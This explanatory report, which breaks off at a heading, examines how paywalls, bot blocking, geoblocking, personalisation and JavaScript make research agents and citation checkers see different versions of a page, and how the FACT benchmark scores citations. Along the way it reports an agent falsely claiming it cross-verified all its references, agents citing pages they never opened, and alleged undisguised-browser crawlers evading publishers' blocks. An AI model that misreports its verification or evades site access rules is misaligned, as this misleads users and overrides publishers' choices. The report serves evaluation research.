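# When a citation checker and a research agent get different versions of the same web page

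## What does it mean to check a research agent's citation?

A research agent is an AI system that takes an open-ended question, searches the web over many steps, and writes a report with links to its sources. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called Deep Research. People use these agents heavily. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for them, takes its tasks from a pool of tens of millions of requests to Perplexity's version alone.

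To check a citation, a checker, who may be a person or a program, opens the link and judges whether the page supports the claim. This is easy for an open government page, but many websites send different content to different visitors. A newspaper may give the agent a full article and later give the checker only two paragraphs and a subscription offer. A careless checker will then blame the agent for a citation that was correct.

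A research agent reads a source by calling a tool. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes its agent's instructions. A search tool takes queries and returns short extracts, called snippets. A browse tool takes one address and returns that page's readable content, and the agent may use it only on addresses that an earlier search returned. The agent must tag each claim it writes with the identifier of the returned text that supports it. The text that the tools returned is the *agent's copy* of the source. A reader of the finished report usually has only an address, and the *checker's copy* is the text a checker gets by opening that address.

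Expert knowledge is a poor substitute for opening the links. In a controlled study in *DeepFact*, by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, PhD-level specialists working without help correctly judged only 60.8% of claims whose answers the researchers already knew. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also warns that a report can score well on overall quality even when nobody can verify its individual citations.

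### Existence, support and reading

Suppose a research agent writes in a report that bus ridership in a city rose by 12% in 2024, and links to an article in the local newspaper. The claim and the URL form one citation pair. Checking the pair can mean asking whether the article exists, whether it supports the claim, or whether the agent read it. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

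Language models can produce plausible web addresses that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from citing a real source that doesn't support the claim, and notes that existing deep-research benchmarks scored support without checking that the cited addresses existed. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) describes a report on AI-based psychotherapy in which the agent listed 24 references and said it had cross-verified all of them. Several had inaccessible addresses or pointed to non-existent entries in PMC, an archive of medical papers. The non-existent entries are clearly the agent's fault, but the inaccessible addresses may not be.

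Even if the newspaper article exists, it may give the 12% for trains, or for 2023, in which case it doesn't support the claim. Agents seem to do worse on support than on existence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models on whether their links worked, whether the pages were on topic, and whether the pages supported the facts cited to them. The models consistently produced working links to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest result across all providers.

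How strictly to judge support is partly a matter of choice. *CompareDR* (2026) tells its judge to check dates, denominators and conditions, and to count a source that backs only one component of a claim as partial support. It also separates support from truth by having the judge give one verdict on whether the cited source backs the claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. Other sources can't make up for a bad citation in the first verdict. For example, an article that never mentions buses doesn't support the claim that bus ridership rose by 12%, even if the claim is true.

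The agent may never have opened the article it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured the share of cited links that several systems had opened while writing. Two systems that the paper calls Luna and Sol opened 9–19% and 16–30%, depending on the test set. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 opened 1.1–3.5% and its Opus 5.5 opened 0.2–2.3%. In 45 of the 65 reports that Luna wrote for one test set, it opened none of the pages it cited. The researchers could not measure the share for Google's Gemini Deep Research, because the interface returns the final report and its links without any browsing steps.

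These figures show that the agent's copy is often a few lines chosen by a search tool, while the checker judges the citation against the whole page, or as much of it as it can get. They do not show that the citations were wrong, since a search extract can contain the sentence the agent needed.

An evaluator can also judge support without opening any link. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compared each sentence of a report with the notes that the agent's own components had passed to the writing step. Their guidelines did not require them to open external links. This method tests whether the report is faithful to the notes, but the annotators cannot tell if the notes misreport the newspaper article.

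### The FACT procedure

Most automated checks go back to the web. A widely used one is part of *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, that experts wrote across 22 fields. The benchmark uses one method, RACE, to score the quality of reports and another, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), to check their citations.

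1. A language model goes through the report and extracts each factual statement together with the address cited for it.
2. The same model looks for statements that share an address and describe exactly the same fact, and keeps one of them. What remains is a set of unique citation pairs.
3. A program fetches the text of each cited page through Jina Reader, a commercial service that turns a web address into plain text for language models.
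4. An LLM judge, which is a language model that receives a claim and a page's text, decides whether the text gives enough evidence for the claim. It answers "support" or "not support".
5. The program counts the verdicts and computes two scores.

Du and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for extraction and judging. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, it agreed with 96% of human annotators' "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts. In May 2026 the *DeepResearch Bench* project moved the FACT step to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and kept Jina Reader for fetching. The human comparison published with that change covered the scoring of report quality, not the FACT step.

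For the scores, let *T* be the set of tasks and |*T*| their number. For each task *t*, let *N*<sub>u,t</sub> be the number of unique pairs in the agent's report and *N*<sub>s,t</sub> the number of those that the judge marked as supported. Then

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

$$\text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}N_{s,t}$$

Calculating accuracy for a report with no citation pairs would require dividing by zero, so Du and colleagues set that task's accuracy to 0. The following invented example has three tasks.

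| Task | Unique pairs | Supported pairs | Accuracy for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 (by rule) |

Citation accuracy is (0.80 + 0.50 + 0) / 3, or 43.3%. Effective citations come to 28 / 3, or about 9.3 per task.

The accuracy figure is an average over tasks, so it can differ noticeably from the share of all pairs that the judge marked as supported, which here is 28 out of 50, or 56%. Averaging also gives pairs unequal weight. One verdict moves the final score by 3.3 percentage points in task A but by only 0.8 in task B, so a page that the checker cannot read matters more in a report with few citations. The rule for empty reports also has a large effect on the score, which would be 65% without task C. The OPPO team's restatement of the formula leaves that rule out, so readers comparing results across papers need to know how each paper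 handled empty reports.

The OPPO team applied the procedure to an extended version of the same tasks, and *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still uses both scores. In the original results, Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of 90.2% with 31 effective citations per task, Google's had 81.4% with 111, and OpenAI's had 78.0% with 41.

### Two fetches of one address

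When a program opens a link, it sends the website's server a request in HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange pages. The request includes the page's address and headers, which are lines of information about the visitor, such as the software it runs (the "user agent"), its preferred language, and any cookies from earlier visits. The server also receives the network address the request came from, and what it sends back can depend on any of this information.

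The server's reply starts with a status code. The code 200 means success, 403 means the server refuses the request, 404 means it found nothing at the address, and 429 means the visitor has sent too many requests. A body containing the page usually follows the code and headers. The website's operator controls both the code and the body, and the two don't have to match. A site can send a login screen with the code 200, and a program that checks only the code will save the login screen as the article.

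A FACT score involves at least two such exchanges for any page that the agent opened. The agent's tools made one while the agent was working, which for OpenAI's reports was some time between 1 April and 8 May 2025, when Du and colleagues collected them. Jina Reader made another afterwards, with different software and from a different network. Where the agent relied on a search extract, the search engine made the earlier fetch, possibly long before the agent started work.

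The documentation for Jina AI's *Reader* shows how much the checker's copy of a page depends on how the checker requests it. By default, the service chooses between a headless browser (a real browser that a program runs without a screen) and a lighter method that does not run the page's JavaScript. It then extracts what looks like the main content but sometimes misses what the user wanted, so the two copies can differ even when the server sent identical pages. The service also caches pages for an hour. If a site refused the service's request, the next request can return the cached refusal, and since several claims in a report often cite the same address, one bad fetch can determine the verdicts on several claim-citation pairs. Users can also choose the country from which a request appears to come, the browser's language, the cookies and the user agent, so two checkers who both report using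 Jina Reader may have sent quite different requests.

Citation accuracy measures how well the agent handled its sources only if the agent and the checker fetched the same text, or at least the same relevant passage. Du and colleagues rely on this condition when they take Perplexity's higher accuracy as a sign that its agent is better at accurately recalling content from the text it retrieved. But the judge was given Jina Reader's text, not the text that the agent retrieved. The benchmark has no agent's copy to compare with, because the file that a developer prepares for scoring contains only an identifier, the question and the finished article for each task.

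In the invented example, suppose two of the supported pairs in task A cite a page where the checker gets a login screen. Evaluators differ on how to treat pages that will not open. If the evaluator counts these pairs as unsupported, citation accuracy drops from 43.3% to 36.7%, even though the report has not changed.

Real scores can move much further than that. Perplexity's agent scored 90.2% in the original results but 5.25% when the OPPO team ran FACT on its extended tasks. The team suggests that the low scores likely reflect its harder prompts, which call for denser reasoning and stricter citation. That may be right, and the product may also have changed between the two runs. Still, the drop is remarkably large for a change of prompts, and failed fetches could produce the same pattern. The cause can't be determined from the two published scores, because neither records what text the judge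 received.

Pages also change or vanish over time, so an article that anyone could open in April may have new text by June, or be gone for everyone. This report is about differences in access, where the same address gives one visitor the article and another visitor something else, even at the same moment.

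## How do paywalls, logins and bot blocking give the agent and the checker different pages?

Publishers use paywalls and logins to restrict pages to people who have paid or have an account, and bot blocking to keep out unwanted programs. The agent may get past any of these barriers when the checker can't, or vice versa.

### Paywalls

Some publishers enforce their paywall on the server, which checks each request for a cookie that identifies a paying subscriber. Without that cookie, the server sends only a teaser (the headline, the opening lines and an offer to subscribe), whether the request comes from a person's browser or a program. The status code is often 200 because the server has responded as the publisher intended.

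A metered paywall lets each visitor read a few articles free, usually per month. The site may track visitors by cookie, account or network address. If a newspaper allows three free articles and a report cites eight of its stories, a person checking the citations can read the first three they open and gets only teasers for the other five. An automated checker that uses a commercial fetching service can have a similar problem when the site counts by network address. The service sends requests for many customers from the same addresses, so other customers may already have used up the free articles.

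With an overlay paywall, the server sends the whole article to everybody, and code in the page then hides most of it behind a subscription box. A simple fetcher that extracts text from the page as it arrived may return the full article, while a human annotator who opens the same link sees two paragraphs. A headless browser could return either version, depending on whether the page's code deletes the text or only covers it. In a FACT check, the LLM judge may therefore receive the full article or just the teaser, depending on which of these two methods Jina Reader uses.

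Many publishers also send the full text of paywalled articles to search engines' crawlers, the programs that collect pages for a search index, so that readers can find the articles by searching. One visitor can therefore get 2,000 words while another gets 60 from the same address at the same time, and neither can tell from its own reply that the other got a different version.

### Logins

A login wall can hide a page even when access is free. Social networks often show a signed-out visitor one post without its replies, or only a sign-in form. Forums may restrict some boards or file attachments to members. The server typically redirects a signed-out visitor to the sign-in page.

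Research agents don't usually have their own accounts on these sites, but some work in the user's browser. *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 announcement by Lee and Becker from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives the example of Gemini or Claude controlling Chrome. If the user has signed in to a forum, such an agent can read and cite whatever the user can read there. The user can open the cited page, but a checker without an account can't, and if the page belongs to a private group, almost nobody else can check the claim.

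@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, a Japanese article about security flaws in the programming language PHP, is behind a free registration wall. A notice near the top says the article is for members only. At least one search index has a copy that continues past the notice with what appears to be the rest of the article. The copy seems to have been extracted automatically, because a sentence introduces three things to check for but the list is missing. It isn't clear how the index got the text. The site may send it to search crawlers, or send it to everyone and hide it with an overlay. Either way, an agent that searched this index would get the article, while a checker who opened the link without registering would probably see only the opening.

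Academic journals mostly sell access to institutions. A university pays for all its members, and the journal's server recognises them by their campus network address or university sign-in. Everyone else typically gets only the abstract. Jaradeh and Auer, in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, point out that agents have no legal right to get past subscription barriers. They argue that agents therefore rely too heavily on open-access work and miss findings held by JSTOR, IEEE Xplore or Elsevier. They report from earlier research on literature reviews that up to 18% of the citations simple agents found led to preprint servers or personal websites instead of indexed journals.

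One proposed remedy is to connect agents to an institution's access system. This would give the agent better sources but make checking harder, because a checker outside the institution could no longer open what the agent had read.

### robots.txt is a request

A website's operator can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of the site. With these lines, the operator asks ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user's question calls for them, to stay away from the whole site. All other programs are allowed in.

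```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

A robots.txt file doesn't stop the server from sending a page to any program that requests it, and the program's operator decides whether to comply. Even so, most large news sites now use one to disallow AI crawlers. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the public-relations software company BuzzStream, checked the robots.txt files of the 50 most visited news sites in the UK and the 50 most visited in the US for rules against 11 AI crawlers. It found that 79% of the sites disallow at least one crawler that gathers training data, and 71% disallow at least one that retrieves pages for live answers. Only 14% disallow all 11, and 18% disallow none.

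Citations depend mainly on the retrieval crawlers, and the rates for these vary a lot.

| Retrieval crawler | Company | Share of sites that disallow it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Web | Anthropic | 66% |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | 49% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 40% |
| Perplexity-User | Perplexity | 17% |

Claude-Web therefore accounts for much of the 71% figure. If OpenAI and Perplexity both followed the rules, ChatGPT-User would stay out of more than twice as many of these sites as Perplexity-User. Two agents that cite the same newspaper article may have obtained its text in quite different ways.

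Blocking also varies by country. *How many news websites block AI crawlers* (Fletcher, 2024) found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. The share was 79% in the US and 20% in both Mexico and Poland, so these rules will probably affect a benchmark whose questions lead to American newspapers more often than one about Polish news. BuzzStream's sample is too different for the two surveys to show a trend.

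A robots.txt rule against AI companies' crawlers often doesn't apply to the checker, because the checker's program has a different name. Where a rule does cover the checker, the checker's operator has to decide whether to comply. A checker that complies won't have the pages that an agent ignoring the rule has read.

### Enforced blocking

A site that wants to keep a program out has to refuse its requests. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who directs search strategy at *The Telegraph*, told BuzzStream that blocking through robots.txt is "almost wholly ineffective" and that publishers need to block programs in their content delivery network. A content delivery network, such as Cloudflare, receives visitors' requests before they reach the site and can refuse them.

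The simplest rule checks the name a program declares in its user-agent header and returns a 403 if that name is on a list. Programs can declare false names, so sites also consider the network address. Some AI companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a site can confirm that a visitor is who it claims to be. Many sites treat requests from commercial data centres with more suspicion than requests from homes. The network can also check whether the visitor's browser matches the software it claims to be, for example in the features it supports and the way it opens a connection. In doubtful cases, the network sends a challenge, a page that runs a test in the browser or sets a puzzle before the server releases the article.

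People pass most bot-detection challenges without much thought. A checking program that can't pass one receives the challenge page and may send its text to the LLM judge as if it were the source.

An agent from a large company may get past bot blocking more easily than the program that checks its work. Lee and Becker explain that Cloudflare blocks bots by default unless it has verified them, and that a verified bot gets in if the site's owner allows its category. To earn verification, an operator must show that it represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. A big AI company has good reason to get verified, but a research group that runs a script on a rented server for a few days probably hasn't done so. Cloudflare's list of bot behaviours has eleven entries, including price scraping, podcast feeds and advertisement checks, but none for checking citations.

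### Cloudflare's new settings and paid access

More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so the settings it recommends affect much of what agents and checkers can read. Lee and Becker divide AI traffic into three categories that every site owner can control. Search bots build an index to answer later questions, training bots collect text to build models, and agent bots, such as ChatGPT-User, visit a page in real time on a person's behalf.

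On 15 September 2026 Cloudflare introduced new settings for these categories, which it announced in *Have it both ways* (2026). For new sites that carry advertising, it recommends allowing search crawlers, refusing AI training, and blocking agents on every page with an advertisement. For other new sites it recommends allowing all three. Older sites that had used either blocking option under the previous "Block AI Bots" switch move to the same settings as new sites with advertising, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*.

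Agents face stricter treatment than AI training does. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* notes that sites cannot yet state a preference about agents, so blocking is their only tool.

Under Cloudflare's July plan, sites that blocked AI training would also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because these crawlers collect pages for both search and training. The September settings let them keep collecting pages for search, because Apple, Google and Microsoft have agreed to let sites opt out of training separately. A site now shuts these crawlers out only if its owner chooses a full block. Few owners seem likely to do so, since Cloudflare reports that fewer than 1% block search crawlers, while 17% restrict AI training.

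A search company can collect the article from a typical news page with advertisements while an agent's live request for the same address fails. The agent can still find and cite the page through the search index. If this becomes more common, agents will rely more on stored text and extracts, and a checker's live fetch will be less likely to match what they read.

A researcher can't tell which bots a site admits by reading its robots.txt. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, observes that Cloudflare now writes this file by default from three settings, which can't be used to set a separate policy for each crawler. A site could use its own rules to admit one company's agent and refuse another's, and the generated file would not show it.

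Payment can also affect which pages a visitor gets. In 2025 Cloudflare introduced Pay Per Crawl, which let sites refuse AI crawlers unless their operators paid. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that its successor, Pay Per Use, pays a site when its content appears in a chatbot's answer. An AI company that joins such a scheme may have text that a checker without an agreement can't fetch.

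### How the agent can have text that the checker can't get

A licence is the most direct way for an agent to get text behind a paywall. Publishers that sign contracts with AI companies typically send them articles through a direct feed, so the companies don't need to crawl the website. OpenAI had signed 17 news deals by February 2025. An agent with a licensed feed may receive a full article and cite its public address, where the checker finds a paywall. Licences differ in what they cover, though. *The Guardian*'s deal with OpenAI, for example, provides for short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT.

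An agent may also read a search company's stored copy of a page. Microsoft's Copilot uses the same crawler as the Bing search engine, so a publisher can block Copilot only by leaving Bing's results too, which few publishers will accept. The stored copy may contain the full text of a paywalled article, and it stays in the index for some time after the publisher changes its rules. A checker who opens the link instead gets whatever the publisher sends to unknown visitors that day.

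Many scientific papers exist both as a free preprint and as a journal article behind a subscription. An agent sometimes reads the preprint but cites the journal page, perhaps because the journal looks more authoritative or because the preprint's page links to it. A checker without a subscription then gets only an abstract that lacks the number the agent reported. Even a checker with journal access may find a mismatch, since authors often revise a paper between preprint and publication. If the sample size changed from 412 to 398, the cited page contradicts the agent's claim even though the agent reported the preprint accurately.

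News articles have copies too, because publishers let other sites republish their work. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes ChatGPT citing Yahoo News's republished copy of a *USA Today* article. This citation is easy to check because it links to the open copy. If an agent read the Yahoo copy but linked to *USA Today*, the checker would get a page that the agent had never opened and that the checker's program might not be able to open either.

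### What happened when publishers blocked the crawlers

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, and it published the results in *Columbia Journalism Review* that March. The researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. Some publishers allowed the tools' crawlers in robots.txt and others disallowed them. The researchers expected the tools to identify articles from publishers that allowed their crawlers and to decline to answer when the publisher disallowed them.

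Access to a publisher's site didn't reliably predict whether a chatbot could identify its articles. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that disallowed its crawler. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine disallowed its crawlers and had no agreement with the company. No publisher in the sample blocked Copilot, but it declined more questions than it answered. Ten publishers allowed Google's Gemini, but it gave only one completely correct answer. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and gave no URL for it, even though the paper's owner had a partnership with OpenAI.

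Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. For xAI's Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages.

The test shows that a rule in robots.txt is a poor predictor of whether an AI tool can identify an article, but it is weaker evidence of how the tool got the text. The researchers say that Perplexity may have ignored *National Geographic*'s rules. However, they chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results. The text was therefore in at least one search index, and a tool could have found the headline and address there without sending a request to the publisher. The researchers note that a tool might also learn about a restricted article from other publications. They ran each query only once, and could see robots.txt files but not any enforced blocks. The products have also changed a great deal since early 2025.

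A more recent study from IPPR, a British think tank, found a similar mismatch in the links that AI tools give. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the researchers put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links. They counted only links in the text of an answer, since a link at the bottom may not have contributed to it. The BBC disallows Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt, yet it was Perplexity's most-cited news source, with 31% of the links to publishers. The BBC did not appear in the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini.

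Perplexity says it respects robots.txt. It says it also works with outside companies that run their own crawlers, and that it has updated its agreements so that these companies respect the file too, particularly for news sites. But Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers that posed as ordinary browsers, which Perplexity disputes. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* reports that Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block it.

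If an outside company collected the BBC article, the agent's copy came from a crawler whose name, location and date of visit the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the BBC's rules about Perplexity what that copy contained.

BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* looked for the same effect in a larger collection of 4 million citations, drawn from 3,600 prompts to ChatGPT and three Google products. About 70% of the ChatGPT citations it counted for leading news sites went to sites that disallow ChatGPT's retrieval crawlers. The business news site CNBC disallowed all the OpenAI crawlers BuzzStream checked for and still appeared in the citations 1,298 times.

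BuzzStream regards this as confirmation that AI companies get round robots.txt, but a citation doesn't prove that anyone fetched the page. BuzzStream's own article explains that a tool can cite a page from the title, address and extract in a list of search results, which may be why readers sometimes click on a source and can't find the wording they expected. Some citations could also stem from older stored copies. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* recalls a November 2025 investigation which found that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, had supplied AI developers with millions of paywalled news articles. A model trained on an article may retain some of its text. However, BuzzStream found that only 15% of the publications cited in its data dated from before ChatGPT's launch, so old text can't account for most of the citations.

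Search extracts seem the most likely explanation for a good part of these results. They don't require the tools to break any rules, and they fit the finding in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing* that several research agents open only a small share of the pages they cite. However, none of the three studies recorded what text the tools received, so they can't show how much each route contributed.

### When the checker can read more than the agent

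A human annotator who subscribes to a newspaper may see a full article when the agent received only a teaser. If the sentence that supports the claim comes after the teaser, the annotator will mark the citation as correct, even though the agent never received that sentence and may have guessed.

An annotator may not realise that their own access affects which page they see. A browser that is already signed in to a newspaper shows the full article with no sign of a paywall. On a university network, a journal's server can recognise the campus address and deliver the full paper without a sign-in, but an annotator who opens the same link from home may find only the abstract. Two annotators can also disagree about a citation because only one of them has a subscription. An evaluator who measures agreement between annotators would count this as a difference in judgement.

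A site may block an AI company's agent that identifies itself by name but admit an automated checker that isn't on its blocklist. The agent would then have worked from a search extract, while the checker gets the full article.

### The date of the check

Access rules can also change overnight. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes organisations around the world scrambling to respond. Some took pages offline until they could install the fixes.

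TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those affected. Several pages of the BBC's news site went offline or became restricted. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took down some supporting services and warned of outages on its wikis. The Internet Archive, where a checker might look for a saved copy of a missing page, was also offline on 21 October, though possibly for another reason.

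The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK government's official economic forecasts, closed its website on 21 October and reopened it by the next day. A report that cited one of those forecasts would have failed a check on the 21st but could have passed a day later. An evaluator who records the date of each fetch can at least spot this kind of failure and try the link again.

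## How do location, personalisation and JavaScript change what a page says?

The agent and the checker can both access a page and still get different text. The server can adapt the page to the visitor's country or to the individual visitor. Many pages also rely on JavaScript to fill in missing content, so the text depends on whether the visitor's software runs the scripts.

### National editions and geoblocking

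A server usually infers a visitor's country from the network address that sent the request. It looks the address up in a database that matches address ranges to places, and these databases contain mistakes. Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026), in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, checked 221 addresses belonging to four virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay a user's traffic through a server in another place. A location database placed 24 of them outside the country the VPN company advertised, and another 24 took too long to answer a test signal from the city where the database placed them. An evaluator who uses a VPN to check pages from the agent's country should therefore verify where the VPN's server really is.

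An online shop may redirect a visitor in Germany from its American page to its German one, where a laptop that the agent saw at $999 costs €1,149. The redirect changes the URL, so a checker that records the final URL can detect it. Other shops keep the same URL and change only the price and currency. A drug company's page may list different approved uses for a medicine in different countries. The server may also change the page's language, sometimes based on the visitor's language header instead of the network address. In all these cases the checker gets a readable page with status code 200, and an LLM judge has no obvious sign that the agent saw a different version.

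Some sites block all visitors from certain countries, a practice called geoblocking. The Conversation's *The web really isn't worldwide* gives several reasons. American companies may have to comply with economic sanctions, shops may not want visitors from countries they don't ship to, and media sites may be unable to comply with another country's privacy laws. Blocking a whole country can also be an easy way to stop hacking attempts from it.

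The status code for a page blocked for legal reasons is 451, but sites also use 403. *ICLab* (2019), a study from a platform that measures internet censorship, found 23 websites that returned 451, to visitors in 21 countries. A few sites had begun sending it to European visitors after the EU adopted its data protection law, the GDPR. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) found "location not supported" notices that servers had sent with the code 200.

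McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *403 Forbidden*, made the first wide-scale measurement of geoblocking. They tested the 10,000 most popular sites from thousands of points in 177 countries and found geoblocking across a wide range of countries and sites. To avoid confusing geoblocking with bot defences, they concentrated on the country-blocking features that large content delivery networks and cloud companies offer their customers. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, identified 546 of 10,000 popular domains as geoblocked in Cuba, which is under a US embargo. Lantern summarises a similar test in which 286 of the top 10,000 domains refused every Russian test point in May 2022.

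Cuba and Russia are extreme cases, and few evaluators work from either. The rates are probably much lower for evaluators in Europe or North America. A European evaluator could still have trouble with reports that cite American local newspapers, since a small paper with few European readers may block those readers rather than comply with the GDPR.

The user's location may not help an evaluator work out which version of a page the agent saw. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on their own servers, asked several companies' AI models about them, and recorded every request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests came from one or two cloud networks. xAI's came from more than a thousand networks, and in a sample of 100 requests only 38 came from hosting companies. All three companies also stored pages fetched for one customer and used them to answer another, even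 when the second customer sent their request from a different country. If a user in Leeds asks an agent about the price of a laptop, the agent may read the version for whatever country the company's server is in, while the user gets the British version when they open the link.

### Personalised pages and price tests

Sites also change pages for individual visitors. A shop may offer a discount to a returning customer it recognises from a cookie, and a signed-in user may see prices or recommendations chosen for that account. Many large sites run A/B tests, which assign each visitor at random to one version of a page and compare how the groups behave. News sites test headlines this way. A cookie normally keeps a returning visitor in the same group, but a fetching program that starts without cookies may get a new assignment each time.

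Suppose a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of visitors get version *i* of a page. If the site assigns the agent and the checker independently, the probability that they get the same version is

$$P(\text{same version}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

With two equally common versions, this is 50%. If 90% of visitors get the standard page and 10% get a variant, it is 82%.

For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to compare the prices that Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, showed different shoppers. In September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. The researchers received prices from 437 people and analysed those from 193, after removing incomplete or incorrect submissions.

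About 74% of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where an item's price varied, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13% and reached 23%. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%.

The shoppers' age, race, gender and income did not explain the differences. Neither did their location, since volunteers together in one conference room got much the same results as those who took part online. Random assignment would produce this pattern, and Instacart did not deny running tests. According to CBS (2025), the company said that ten retail partners used the tests and that they were not dynamic pricing, because prices never changed in real time. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company stopped the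 programme on 22 December.

An agent that correctly reported the eggs at $3.99 could still have failed a check. If the five prices were equally common, a checker would have seen the agent's price only a fifth of the time. Personalisation is less of a problem on a news or reference page, where most of it is in the recommendations and advertisements around the article and doesn't affect whether the article supports a claim.

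### HTML before and after the scripts run

A browser runs the scripts that a page's HTML contains or refers to, and these can add, change or remove parts of the page, often using data that they request separately. A plain HTTP client, such as the command-line program cURL, saves the HTML that the server sends but doesn't run the scripts. *Apophanies Epiphanies* (2020), a study of web crawlers, reports that over 95% of the 100,000 most popular sites used JavaScript in August 2019. Many of these sites still have their main text in the HTML, so a plain client often works well enough.

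It doesn't work for a page that loads its figures with JavaScript. Suppose the claim that bus ridership rose by 12% in 2024 cites the transport authority's statistics page, and the server sends this HTML:

```html
<h1>Bus ridership</h1>
<p>Millions of journeys per year.</p>
<div id="figures">Loading...</div>
<script src="/ridership.js"></script>
```

The script replaces "Loading..." with a table that has column headings but no rows. It then requests the figures from another address on the site and adds them when they arrive three seconds later.

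| How the checker fetches the page | Text it extracts |
|---|---|
| Plain HTTP client | Bus ridership. Millions of journeys per year. Loading... |
| Headless browser that stops after one second | Bus ridership. Millions of journeys per year. Year, Journeys. |
| Full browser that waits for the figures | Bus ridership. Millions of journeys per year. Year, Journeys. 2023, 41.2. 2024, 46.1. |

Only the full browser gets the numbers, which a judge can use to calculate a rise of 11.9%. All three fetches return status code 200. The headless browser's copy is perhaps the most misleading, because the word "Loading" has gone and the page looks complete even though the numbers are missing.

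In October 2026, Zhang fetched several thousand pages with both a plain client and a headless browser, and a language model labelled what each received. The sample included popular sites and pages that AI systems had cited. Of the pages whose main content the browser received, 11.4% were unusable in the plain client's copy. Most of these copies were empty page frames, challenges that only the plain client received, or pages that had lost more than half their content. Examples include product listings that contained only the word "Loading" and sports pages without the scores.

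Smaller losses were more common. Zhang compared the sentences and numbers in the two copies of 3,307 pages where both clients got content. The plain client kept a median of 98.5%, but on 17.3% of pages it lost more than a tenth. A loss of that size may not matter to a judge unless it includes the table the claim depends on.

Using a browser doesn't completely solve the problem. The headless browser failed to get the content of 6.5% of the pages where the plain client succeeded, mostly because it couldn't load the page or received a refusal, an empty frame or a consent form. Zhang opened 50 pages in an ordinary desktop browser for comparison and found that the headless one had missed the main content on 3 of the 47 that could be compared. The headless browser also took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, against 1.6 for the plain client, which is a good reason to avoid it when checking thousands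 of citations.

Some text appears only after the visitor does something, so waiting longer doesn't help. Some pages load later sections as the visitor scrolls, and others keep text behind a "read more" button or a tab. A headless browser gets this text only if its operator has programmed it to scroll and click.

Consent banners can also affect the text a client gets from a page, especially in Europe. The page usually contains the article as well as the banner, so a text extractor can pick up both. But some publishers send only a consent form until the visitor answers it. The language model in Zhang's study classified only 21 of 4,560 responses to the plain client this way, though Zhang fetched everything from one location and the rate could be higher elsewhere.

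### Which AI fetchers run scripts?

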